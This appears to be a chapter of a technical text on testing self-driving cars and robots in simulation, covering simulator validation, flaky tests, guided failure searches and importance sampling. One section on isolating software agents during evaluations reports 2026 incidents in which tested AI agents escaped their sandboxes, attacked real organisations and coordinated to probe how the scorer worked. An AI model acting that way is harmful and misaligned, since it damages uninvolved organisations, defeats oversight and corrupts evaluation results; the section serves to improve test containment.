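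ARRNet requires at least five repeats of each trial. With five, a single miss brings the detection rate down to 80%, so the robot has to detect all five obstacles. A robot that detects only 55% of obstacles would still detect all five one time in twenty. By the 3/n rule, showing a detection rate of 95% takes about 60 trials without a miss.

These ranges let a site run the test on an ordinary day, but two robots tested at opposite ends of them face different test conditions. ARRNet tells testers to keep conditions consistent for comparisons and to report the actual values. Anyone rebuilding the trial in a simulator also needs those values.

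### Checking a simulator against the track

The basic check is to run the same concrete scenario on a test track and in simulation, then compare the results. Reisgys and colleagues did this for the driver-assistance software of a Daimler truck. On the track, the truck drove at motorway speed towards a stationary car five times. In another scenario, it turned right across a pedestrian's path three times. They ran each scenario only once in software-in-the-loop simulation because the simulator's results hardly varied.

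The team required the two runs to have the same verdict on every criterion, such as whether the truck avoided a collision and whether it gave a warning, braked partially or braked fully. The trajectories also had to be close. Because two runs never unfold at exactly the same pace, the team first used dynamic time warping to match each point of one run to the corresponding point of the other. They then measured the largest difference in position and the average differences in speed and heading.

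The team based the limits for these differences on how much repeated track runs differ from one another. They set each limit to cover 95% of the differences between track runs, with 95% confidence. A simulated run within the limits is therefore about as close to a track run as another track run would be.

In the motorway scenario, the simulation and the track gave the same pass-or-fail verdict in all five comparisons, but their trajectories matched in only three. The team then added an error to the simulated sensor's distance reading, which made the truck brake earlier. All the verdicts still matched, but none of the trajectories did. Anyone who checked only the verdicts would have accepted a simulation with a faulty sensor. The turning scenario had the opposite problem. All three trajectories matched, but in one track run the driver had braked instead of the assistance system.

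The method sets wider limits when there is less track data, so a team that does less track testing gives its simulator an easier test. The limit on position for the turn, based on three track runs, was nearly three times as large as the one for the motorway, based on five, though some of that difference may be real variation. Reisgys and colleagues call a match between single runs "plausibilization" and reserve "validation" for comparisons based on repeated runs both on the track and in the simulator. They do not claim that their own comparisons validate the simulator.

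### Right on average

A simulator can match the track's average results and still give wrong verdicts. Suppose a real car takes two-thirds of a second to apply its brakes and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. An engineer leaves the delay out of the simulator and compensates by weakening the simulated brakes to 5 metres per second every second. The team then runs three matched cases, each with an obstacle at a different distance.

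| Speed | Distance to obstacle | Stopping distance on the track | Stopping distance in the simulator | Verdict on the track | Verdict in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 12 m | 14 m | 10 m | Collision | Pass |
| 72 km/h | 50 m | 42 m | 40 m | Pass | Pass |
| 108 km/h | 87 m | 84 m | 90 m | Pass | Collision |

The simulated and real cars both stop in 46.7 metres on average, and each collides in one of three runs. A validation report that gave only those two figures would look excellent, even though the simulator predicts the wrong outcome in two of the three runs. The simulator's users would spend time on a problem at motorway speed that the real car does not have, and would miss the one it has in town.

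The delay adds distance in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the two errors can cancel only near one speed, which here is 84 km/h. The team could fairly claim that the simulator predicts stopping distance to within 2 metres between about 72 and 93 km/h on the surface they tested. At 50 km/h, the simulated car stops nearly 4 metres shorter than the real one.

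A useful statement about a simulator has to include such a range. Reisgys and colleagues adopt a definition that requires satisfactory accuracy within a domain of applicability, judged against the intended use. An error of 2 metres is harmless when the obstacle is 50 metres away and the car needs 42 metres to stop, but it can decide whether the car passes when there is only 1 metre to spare. So some of the matched cases should lie close to the pass boundary. Some should also be cases that nobody used to tune the simulator. Authorities that accept simulated evidence for certification have their own credibility requirements.

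### The same test in another simulator

Many research groups have no test track, and some of them have checked one simulator against another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing a system that warns the driver about pedestrians. In each simulator, the researchers built the simplest scene they could, with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program then looked for dangerous cases by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction, producing 400 cases in each simulator. The researchers called a case unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect the person.

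Of the 229 cases that were unsafe in PreScan, only 78 (34%) remained unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In most of the others, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. Another 38 cases went from safe to unsafe, so the verdict changed for 189 of the 400 cases (47%). The simulators agreed much better in the other direction. Of the 236 cases that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan, and no safe case became unsafe, so only 6% of verdicts changed.

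The search probably explains some of this, because it keeps the cases that are worst in the simulator it runs in. Even a small difference in how people and cars move will tend to make those cases less extreme in another simulator. This effect cannot explain the 38 cases that got worse, or the large difference between the two directions. The only diagnosis common to the simulators was that the system failed in every case where the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

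*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports similar disagreement among three simulators common in research. In the paper's example, the same lane-keeping software drives the same 70-metre road with three bends, staying in its lane in one simulator and leaving it in the other two. When the researchers searched for failures in a single simulator, 47% of those they found occurred in all three. Their method, which runs every candidate test in two simulators during the search and favours cases on which both agree, raised this to 70%.

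They treat a failure that occurs in all three simulators as a true defect of the driving software. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate first, but it is an assumption. All three simulators can share a mistake, such as making wet roads look too clean, and a failure that appears in only one may be real if that simulator is right. Borg and colleagues point out that PreScan concentrates on physics and mechanics and Pro-SiVIC on sensors, so an engineer who suspects a camera problem has reason to take a failure that appears only in Pro-SiVIC seriously. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) comes a little closer to an outside check. It found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual model of a particular vehicle, better than either did alone, though the twin is itself a simulation.

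### The same test, run twice

Even a single simulator may give different verdicts when the same test is repeated. Programmers call such tests flaky. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) reran randomly generated tests in five set-ups, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG with various driving systems. The verdict changed for between 1% and 74% of tests, depending on the set-up and what they measured. Verdicts changed least in the simple lane-keeping set-up.

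In one of their examples, a car starts twice from the same position behind a bicycle, avoiding it in one run and hitting it in the other. Both runs look realistic, and a real car might well vary in this way. In another example, a car drives normally the first time but later veers off the road for no apparent reason, crosses a car park and crashes into a building, which looks like a fault in the equipment.

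In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran all 220 scenarios of Bench2Drive, a published benchmark for CARLA, ten times each. In 96 of them (44%), the number of violations differed between runs. The number can differ without changing the verdict, because a car that runs one red light in one run and two in another fails both times. Collisions with other vehicles were among the violations that varied most. In one motorway cut-in scenario, the other car sometimes got ahead before changing lanes and caused a severe crash. At other times it stayed behind, and the car under test recovered from a lighter collision.

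The same researchers found differences in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. They used different scenarios and a different driving program there, so the two figures can't be used to rank the simulators. They also report that pairs of CARLA runs are on average less than 10% similar after 12 seconds. The runs are more alike than this suggests, because the researchers multiply together the similarities of every observation and action, and 12 seconds contain 480 of these. An average similarity of 99.5% at each would be enough to bring the product down to 10%.

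In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs had already diverged within the first three observations, so most of the variation begins when the simulator sets up the scene. Likely causes include parallel tasks that finish in a different order each time, rounding errors, and events timed by the computer's clock instead of the simulated one. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) separates this kind of variation from randomness in the algorithms. The distinction is useful because testers can control deliberate randomness by fixing the seed of the random number generator, but this doesn't control the order in which parallel tasks finish.

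The York experiments at the T-junction also used CARLA, so the simulator may have caused some of the random variation in their crash counts.

Some researchers remove flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and that the team discarded them. This gives cleaner data, but it is a poor rule for a shared test suite. A case in which the car has centimetres to spare is more likely to flip between passing and failing than an easy one, so discarding every case that flips makes the suite easier.

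Repeating the runs keeps those cases but makes the number of repeats part of the pass rule. For example, a car might crash in 10% of runs of a certain case. If any crash fails the case, as in the Michigan test, the car passes 90% of the time with one run, 73% with three and 35% with ten. Borg and colleagues repeated each Pro-SiVIC case 20 times to cope with lost data and used the most common result. Under that rule, the same car would almost always pass. Two laboratories that share every scenario file but repeat the runs differently are therefore applying different standards. Reporting the proportion of failed runs avoids this problem and distinguishes a car that crashes once in ten runs from one that crashes nine times.

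Repeating tests takes a lot of time, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test would be flaky. The classifiers achieved F1 scores of 82% to 96% on three set-ups. The F1 score falls when a classifier misses flaky tests or flags steady ones. A tester could use such a classifier to decide which cases to rerun, but would still need to rerun any test whose verdict is near the boundary.

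### Keeping a software agent inside the test

A software agent's test environment consists of the same things as the world outside: files, accounts and network connections. A simulated car cannot leave its simulator, but a software agent is confined only if the tester builds a boundary. The specification of the test environment should therefore include isolation, just as the specification of a test track includes ground friction.

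The boundary has to separate the agent from real organisations, from other agents in the same evaluation, and from the program that scores it. The harness, which gives the agent its tools and can affect the score, must not let the agent cross this boundary. Testers should check the boundary with harmless requests before the first run. They also need monitoring that the agent cannot alter and someone with the authority to stop the test.

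In 2026, two leading AI companies found that their test environments had failed to contain the models being tested. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

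The organisations attacked had not agreed to take part in a test and had no reason to expect one. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An escape from a software test can be harder to notice than a car going through a test track's fence, so a tester without outside monitoring may learn of it from the victim.

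Such a failure also makes the score less reliable. An evaluator who runs 1,200 isolated agents expects 1,200 separate attempts, but the attempts are not separate if the agents share messages and files. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. An agent that knows what the scorer checks can try to pass the check instead of doing the task, and a high score is then weak evidence of its skill. The evaluator has to discard the affected runs or show that the contact did not change the results, which would be hard with 70,000 messages.

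Strict isolation makes a test less realistic. An agent that researches questions online needs something that behaves like the web, so a tester who cuts the connection has to supply a copy. That copy is also a simulator, and an agent may do well on its saved pages but badly on live ones that change or fail to load. Testers therefore need to run matched trials on the copy and the real web, using tasks where the agent can do no harm.

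## Searching for failures quickly

A tester with a trustworthy simulator still has to decide which cases to run. Tahir and Alexander's T-junction alone would take 57 years to run in full, and a competent car would pass most of the cases. Stress testing means seeking or creating the conditions under which a system fails. It usually starts from a logical scenario, such as the cut-in with its ranges of gaps and closing speeds. The tester defines a score for how close a run came to failure, runs a few cases, and uses their scores to choose the next ones.

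The score has to measure how close each safe run came to a crash. If it records only whether the car crashed, a cut-in that ends 10 centimetres from the other car's bumper scores the same as one that ends 10 metres away, and nothing guides the search until it finds a crash by luck. Testers therefore use quantities such as the smallest distance between the cars or the shortest time to a collision.

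### From random sampling to guided search

Random sampling doesn't need a score for how close each run came to failure. It draws each case independently, so a near miss doesn't help it choose the next one. If one case in a thousand fails, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding a failure, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule.

Genetic search keeps a population of test cases and creates new ones from the most dangerous. It mixes the parameter values of two surviving cases, changes some of them slightly at random, runs the new cases and repeats the process. Suppose one surviving cut-in has a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and another has a gap of 8 metres and a closing speed of 3 metres per second. The first requires the car to brake at only 1.7 metres per second squared, and the second at only 0.6. A new case with the short gap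 and the high closing speed requires 6.3, which is emergency braking. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, cite an evolutionary search that exposed failures in a robot's obstacle avoidance that manual and random testing often missed, but they note that such methods need a lot of configuration.

A guided search can get stuck on the worst case it has found if every small change makes that case safer, even when a worse one exists elsewhere. Restarting from several random points reduces this risk. If the simulator gives different results on identical runs, a case may also crash once by chance and lead the search to generate many harmless variants of it. Rerunning the worst cases before varying them helps, but leaves time for fewer new cases.

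Testers can also search over human behaviour. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes a factory cell in which a worker brings parts to a robot arm and a driverless cart takes them away. The worker's cycle has six steps, each of which can be one of four actions: walking to the other station, picking up a part, waiting or putting the part down. That gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Allowing five walking speeds and a five-by-five grid of places to put the part raises the total to 512,000.

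Huck and colleagues first discard impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking it up. If too many remain, they start with those closest to the correct sequence, counting each omitted, added, replaced or swapped step as one mistake. Their risk score is zero while the robot moves slowly. It rises as a fast-moving robot gets closer to the worker, exceeds 1 on contact, and is higher for harder collisions. The program runs sequences at normal settings to estimate their risk, then varies the walking speed and the position of the part to increase that risk. Starting with the fewest mistakes is a rough way of favouring plausible failures, since a worker is more likely to swap two steps than to do all six in a random order.

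### Falsification against formal rules

Falsification is a search for a run that breaks a rule written in formal logic. One common language, signal temporal logic, can express rules such as "the car always stays more than 2 metres from any pedestrian". Software calculates a robustness value for each run, which for this rule is the smallest distance during the run minus 2. A smallest distance of 2.6 metres gives a value of 0.6, while 1.5 metres gives −0.5, which means the run has broken the rule. The aim of the search is to push the value below zero.

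The robustness of a combination of rules is the lowest of their separate values. If one value is in metres and another in metres per second, the tester has to rescale them before comparing them, and the choice of scale affects which rule the search mainly targets.

Sometimes a car has to break one rule to obey another. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen into the road. The benchmark therefore ranks 19 driving rules, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to keeping passengers comfortable. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to a run's error value, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, a collision adds 8 and the other rules add 4, 1 and 1, so a collision outweighs breaking all the others together. When people chose between pairs of driving trajectories,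 the ranking agreed with the majority 81% of the time, while individual people typically agreed with the majority about 84% of the time.

The benchmark has 200 scenarios of ordinary traffic and 27 based on collision reports that California collects from companies testing driverless cars. Chang and colleagues ran each scenario in MetaDrive with 30 sets of parameter values, and a search program chose later values based on earlier results. Each run takes about 20 seconds, so testing one system on the whole suite takes 38 hours. They tested both a simple program that follows a set path and a driving policy trained by trial and error.

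Between 77% and 99% of runs included at least one rule violation, depending on the system and the type of scenario. Drifting out of the lane counts as a violation, so these runs did not necessarily end in a crash. Chang and colleagues report no comparison with random sampling, and systems this simple could break a rule in most random runs too, so the search may have contributed little.

A scenario taken from a real collision is not necessarily hard for every system. In scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the path-following program had an average error of 0.47 in the collision scenarios and 0.13 in ordinary traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1. But in scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists, the trained policy had a lower average error in the collision scenarios (0.11) than in ordinary traffic (0.16).

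### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A search based only on danger may instead find a crash that requires a pedestrian to sprint into the road just as two sensors fail. That crash is possible, but an engineer would usually prefer to learn first about one that requires only a pedestrian stepping out slightly late and an ordinary sensor error.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) treats the simulator as a sequential decision problem, or Markov decision process. At each time step, an adversary, a program that controls the surroundings, chooses a disturbance. The simulator applies it, the system under test responds, and the simulator returns the disturbance's probability and whether a failure has occurred. The adversary only has to be able to reset the simulator, advance it by one step and check whether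 the run has ended, so it does not need access to the internals of the simulator or the system under test.

In one of their examples, a car is 35 metres from a crosswalk and travelling at 11.2 metres per second as a pedestrian sets off to cross. The adversary controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensor readings. A collision counts as a failure. At each step, the adversary receives one of these rewards:

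- 0 if the run has reached a failure
- −α − βd if time has run out without a failure, where α is a large penalty, d is the distance from failure and β sets how much that distance matters
- log P(a) otherwise, where P(a) is the probability of the disturbance a

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so adding the logarithms of the step probabilities gives the logarithm of the sequence's probability. Among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest reward is therefore the most likely. The large penalty ensures that even an improbable failure has a higher reward than a run without a failure.

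For the crosswalk, α is 100,000 and β is 10,000. A run that ends with the pedestrian 3 metres from the car scores −130,000, and one that ends at 1 metre scores −110,000. This difference guides the adversary towards a collision before it has found one. The adversary improves by reinforcement learning, which means trying many sequences and shifting towards those that scored higher. One such method, Monte Carlo tree search, treats each choice of disturbance as a branch. It uses most of its runs on the branches that have scored highest but occasionally tries others.

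### Which failure is more likely?

Koren and colleagues' simplest example is a cart that has to keep a pole balanced while random forces push it. Suppose the forces are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so the density of a force x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Compare two runs of ten steps that both end with the pole falling. The first has one push of 3 standard deviations and nine of zero, so the exponent in its density is −3²/2 = −4.5. The second has three pushes of 2 standard deviations and seven of zero, so its exponent is −3 × 2²/2 = −6. The first run's density is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the second's, so the search should rank it higher.

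This comparison works only because both runs have the same number of steps. Each step also multiplies the density by a constant of about 0.4, even if its push is zero. If the hard push took two more steps to bring the pole down, the logarithm of its density would fall by another 1.84, and it would rank below the three moderate pushes.

In the crosswalk example, Koren and colleagues replace the logarithm with the Mahalanobis distance, a penalty that is zero for an average disturbance and so does not penalise extra steps. For a single standard normal force, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Because the distance is not squared, it also changes the ranking of failures. One push of 3 has a penalty of 3, while two pushes of 2 have a total penalty of 4, so the adversary would choose the single push. But the exponents in the normal density are −4.5 and −4, so the two smaller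 pushes are about 1.6 times as likely. A search with this penalty favours plausible failures but may not return the most likely one.

### Aircraft on crossing paths

In 2015, Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to ACAS X, software designed to replace the system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time.

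The simulator modelled the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots, with too many random quantities to control one by one, so the adversary chose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. This makes the method easy to attach to a complicated simulator, but neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the adversary cannot make a pilot's response slightly slower by changing the seed slightly. Koren and colleagues report an infinite penalty for a run without a failure. The search found various failures. In one, the aircraft had to cross paths, and the pilots' responses to the software's instructions brought the aircraft too close together.

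These rankings depend on the accuracy of the simulator's probabilities. If its pilots respond slowly ten times as often as real ones, the search will overestimate the likelihood of every failure that requires a slow response. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and that it can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

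They also argue that the most likely failure sets a bound on the others, since none can be more likely. This limits the probability of each failure but not their total probability. A thousand different failures, each half as likely as the most likely one, have a combined probability 500 times as high as that one.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An adversary can succeed by swerving into the car being tested from a metre away. No driver could avoid that crash, so it isn't evidence that the car drove badly. Liu and colleagues calculated which crashes were unavoidable and excluded them from their cut-in test, which was possible because the other car followed a fixed path. Tests in which the adversary steers freely need a different check.

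In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay each collision with the adversary's path unchanged and a reference driver controlling the speed of the car under test. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the original collision to the system under test. The main reference driver comes from United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which describes how a careful and competent driver would respond. This driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared.

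Their generator, CARS, repeatedly selects the nearby vehicle best placed to cause a conflict. It produces that vehicle's movements with a model trained on recorded city driving, then refines them by reinforcement learning. They compared it with three other generators. The approximate totals in the table are calculated from the counts and percentages they report.

| Generator | Collisions | Avoidable by the reference driver | Time the adversary's motion exceeds the limits for realistic driving |
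|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | about 29 | 44.8% | 13% |
| Bezier-CAT | about 570 | 21.1% | 73% |
| STRIVE | about 410 | 7.3% | 36% |

More than nine in ten of STRIVE's collisions would therefore have been poor evidence against the car. SafeSim's figure is uncertain, because 13 avoidable collisions out of 29 are compatible with a true share between about 26% and 64%. CARS rewards its adversary for approaching and hitting the car, but has no separate reward for making the crash avoidable. Its high share of avoidable crashes probably comes from the realistic movements and gradual approaches that its training encourages.

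The verdict also depends on the reference driver. Xiao and colleagues repeated the check with a Japanese model of a competent driver, which avoided 79.7% of the CARS collisions, and with a formal model of safe distances, which avoided 97.1%. All three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none avoided another 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, the verdict on whether the car was at fault depends on which one the tester chooses. A shared test that uses this check should therefore specify the reference driver in its pass rule.

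All three references can brake but not steer. This makes the check less suitable for roundabouts, where the share of crashes that the main reference avoided fell to 57.5%. A driver who could steer might have avoided more of them. In the replay, the adversary also follows exactly the same path even if the car brakes earlier, which a real driver might not do. CARS uses only one adversary at a time and includes no pedestrians or cyclists.

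### Asking a language model for edge cases

Language models can also choose the next case, since they can propose a difficult situation from a written description. Hodge and colleagues used two of them on a laptop to test a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model writes a layout, the other criticises it, and the first revises it. The robot attempts each finished layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds 45 times or fewer, crashes more than 24 times, or reaches less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the program prompts the models for a similar layout. Otherwise it prompts them for a different one.

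They generated 512 layouts this way and 512 with each of two random generators, giving 25,600 runs per method. The robot collided more often and succeeded less often in the language models' layouts. But the models usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while both random generators varied these numbers. Some of the difference may therefore come from longer tasks in more crowded rooms. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would be a fairer comparison.

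The random layouts also covered the room more evenly. Hodge and colleagues recommend using random generation for breadth and the language models for difficult cases.

Some layouts contained more than 10 obstacles, despite explicit instructions to the model. Others blocked access to a tile or trapped the robot, so the robot could fail because the task was impossible rather than because it navigated badly. A path-finding program could reject impossible layouts before the robot attempts them, if it accounts for the robot's width and turning ability.

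Language models can also turn records of past crashes into tests. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, sampled 100 of the 2,538 cases in an American crash database. A model read each case's written summary and sketch and filled in a structured description of the road, weather, vehicles and traffic rules. They checked 50 of these descriptions against versions written by people and found that between 97% and 100% of the details were correct, depending on the category. Software then generated 2,000 random variants of each scenario for Autoware to drive in CARLA.

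The simulated runs reproduced the traffic violations in the original reports, but some of these violations were built into the test. In one scenario, the crash report described a brake failure, so the reconstruction forced the car into the junction. That run shows that the reconstruction worked, but it isn't evidence that Autoware would enter the junction without being forced. The method is useful for producing realistic starting scenarios, which a search could then make harder.

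### One fault found many times

A search that finds a fault tends to find it again. Two of the three layouts on which Hodge and colleagues' robot scored worst had obstacles packed around the starting point. The program was designed to seek variants of layouts that caused trouble. Such variants help an engineer find the limits of a fault, but they can make one weakness look like many separate ones.

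A search can penalise cases that resemble those it has already tried. Hodge and colleagues ask the model for something different and show it short descriptions of recent layouts. The small models they use can process only a limited amount of text, so older descriptions drop off the list and the model may repeat those layouts. Failures with different parameter values can also share a cause. For example, a car that does not account for the length of a lorry could hit one at several junctions and speeds, and each crash would look like a new failure.

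Chang and colleagues count distinct combinations of broken rules instead. Their trained policy broke the rules in 350 different combinations in ordinary traffic with pedestrians. In one run of a junction scenario, the car collided with an oncoming vehicle, and in another run of the same scenario it swerved off the road to avoid the vehicle. Late detection of the oncoming vehicle could explain both outcomes, so the count of combinations may be much higher than the number of faults.

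The most reliable remedy is to fix the fault and search again. If similar failures continue, either the fix was incomplete or there is another fault. Only the developer can fix the system, so an independent tester who treats it as a black box has to group the failures by their apparent cause and inspect examples from each group.

### No failures, or hundreds

A search that finds no failures does not show that the system is safe. If 3,000 independent random cut-ins produce no crash, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the crash rate for cut-ins drawn the same way. The rule does not apply to a guided search of 3,000 runs, because each run depends on the previous ones and most of them may test a small part of the scenario space. The search may also use the wrong score. A search for short distances between cars would do little to find Autoware's unexpected stops at roundabouts, where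 the nearest car could be far away.

Testers can check a search by seeding the system with known faults, repeating the search from different starting points, and comparing it with random sampling over the same number of runs. A search that misses a seeded fault or does no better than random sampling deserves little confidence when it finds nothing. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because the tester had to think of the seeded faults, and the real ones may be quite different.

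The number of failures a search finds can't be used to calculate a real-world failure rate, because a better search would find more failures in the same system. Suppose a car crashes in one of every 100,000 real cut-ins. A good search might find the dangerous combination of conditions after 100 runs, then spend another 400 runs on similar conditions and produce 300 crashes. The car would have crashed in 60% of the tests, but it would crash in only 0.001% of cut-ins on the road.

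The count is also a poor basis for comparing systems. CARS produced 408 collisions with the planner used in its training, and about 180 and 315 with two other planners that faced the same trained adversary. The first planner may be worse, or the adversary may have learned its particular weaknesses. To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs to know how often each case occurs in real traffic and how likely the test was to select it, so that importance sampling can correct for the oversampling of dangerous cases.

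## Estimating how often a system fails

Importance sampling converts the crash count from a deliberately dangerous test into an estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic. The tester chooses how often each kind of case occurs in the test, then weights each crash by how often that kind of case occurs on the road divided by how often it occurs in the test.

### A thousandth of a crash

Let p(x) be the probability of a case x in real traffic, and c(x) the probability that the car crashes in that case. The real crash rate R is the sum over all cases:

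R = Σ p(x) c(x).

The test selects each case with a different probability, q(x). Multiplying and dividing every term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

R = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x).

This is now an average over the cases in the test, with each crash weighted by w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The tester can therefore run n cases, add up the weights of those that end in a crash, and divide by n.

Suppose that a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with other cars, and that the test raises this to 1 in 10. Each dangerous cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 test encounters, about 100 are dangerous. If the car crashes in 20 of these and in none of the others, the estimate is

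20 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00002,

or 2 crashes in 100,000 encounters. A tester who sampled natural traffic would need about a million encounters to see 20 crashes. The precision would be about the same, because it depends mainly on the number of crashes. With 20 of them, the 95% range is roughly 1.2 to 3.1 in 100,000 either way.

Each of the 900 ordinary encounters has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, because such encounters are slightly rarer in the test than on the road. The tester can check the calculation by averaging the weights of all the runs, including those without a crash. The average should be close to 1.

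### How the estimate goes wrong

The weights depend on natural frequencies, which the tester must get from recorded driving. If dangerous cut-ins actually occur in 1 of every 2,000 encounters, the correct weight is 0.005 and the true rate is 10 in 100,000, five times the estimate. The test results would not reveal the mistake, because the car would still crash 20 times and the weights would still average 1. Running another million test encounters would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

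A different error occurs when the test leaves out a dangerous case, which makes the estimated crash rate too low. Suppose that the car also crashes whenever a lorry ahead sheds its load, which happens in 1 of every 50,000 encounters. This adds 2 crashes per 100,000 encounters and doubles the true rate. If the simulator has no falling loads, q(x) is zero for that case and no weighting can correct the estimate. Every case that can cause a crash in traffic must therefore have some chance of occurring in the test.

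A short test will usually miss an event that has only a small chance of appearing. If falling loads stay close to their natural frequency, only about 2% of tests with 1,000 encounters will include one. The other 98% will still give an estimate of about 2 in 100,000. In the few tests that do include one, the resulting crash will have a weight of about 1.1, and the estimate will be more than 110 in 100,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many such tests is correct, but almost every individual test gives a wrong estimate.

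The ordinary encounters in the example have the same weakness. By the 3/n rule, 900 of them without a crash rule out only crash rates above 0.33%, more than 150 times the overall estimate. The range of 1.2 to 3.1 in 100,000 is valid only if other evidence shows that the car handles ordinary encounters safely.

The best choice of q(x) is proportional to p(x) × c(x), which favours cases that are both common in traffic and likely to end in a crash. If the car always responded to the same case in the same way, every run would end in a crash with a weight of exactly R, so a single run would give R. But testers would have to know c(x) already, so in practice they need a rough model of which cases are likely to cause a crash.

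### Mostly natural traffic

A trip contains thousands of decisions by other drivers, so its weight is a product of ratios, one for each time step. Each ratio is the probability of the other drivers' actions in natural traffic divided by their probability in the test. The probabilities of the tested car's own decisions cancel out because the car decides the same way in both kinds of traffic, so the tester can calculate the weight without knowing how the car works.

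The estimate can be unstable when each weight is a product of many factors. If the test gives a dangerous manoeuvre a 10% chance at each time step, every step without one multiplies the weight by about 1/0.9. After 50 such steps the weight is 194, while a trip on which the manoeuvre happens immediately might have a weight of 0.001. An average of such unequal weights converges very slowly.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by changing the traffic only occasionally. In a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, the other cars drive like recorded human drivers most of the time, but at a few critical moments one of them is more likely than a human driver to make a dangerous manoeuvre. The team trained the other cars to choose when to do this and which manoeuvre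 to make.

Training these programs is difficult because most moments in traffic are uneventful and teach them almost nothing about danger. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) removed the uneventful moments and trained the program only on the safety-critical ones. It reported that the resulting tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as natural driving. For a car that crashes as often as a human driver in Michigan, natural driving produces 20 crashes in about 6.7 million miles. The reported speed-up would reduce this to between 67 and 6,700 miles. The cross-entropy method is another way of learning q(x). It repeatedly adjusts the sampling probabilities towards the cases that came closest to failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extended it to sequences of decisions.

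The Driving Intelligence Test, in which Autoware drove whole trips, uses the 2021 approach. At each time step, the program multiplies the natural probability of every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. This product is the p(x) × c(x) of the ideal test. The program adds up these products for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary, and the others continue to drive naturally.

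In an earlier version of the study, from May 2025, Liu and colleagues explain that the program multiplies the base probability of a predicted collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. A base probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore becomes 1 in 10 at an intersection, with a weight of 0.001, as in the worked example. At a roundabout it becomes 1 in 100, with a weight of 0.01. Fewer than 10% of real collisions happen at roundabouts, and the lower limit keeps them from taking up too much of the test. This description is a better basis for rebuilding the test than the formula printed in 2026, whose probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of 1.

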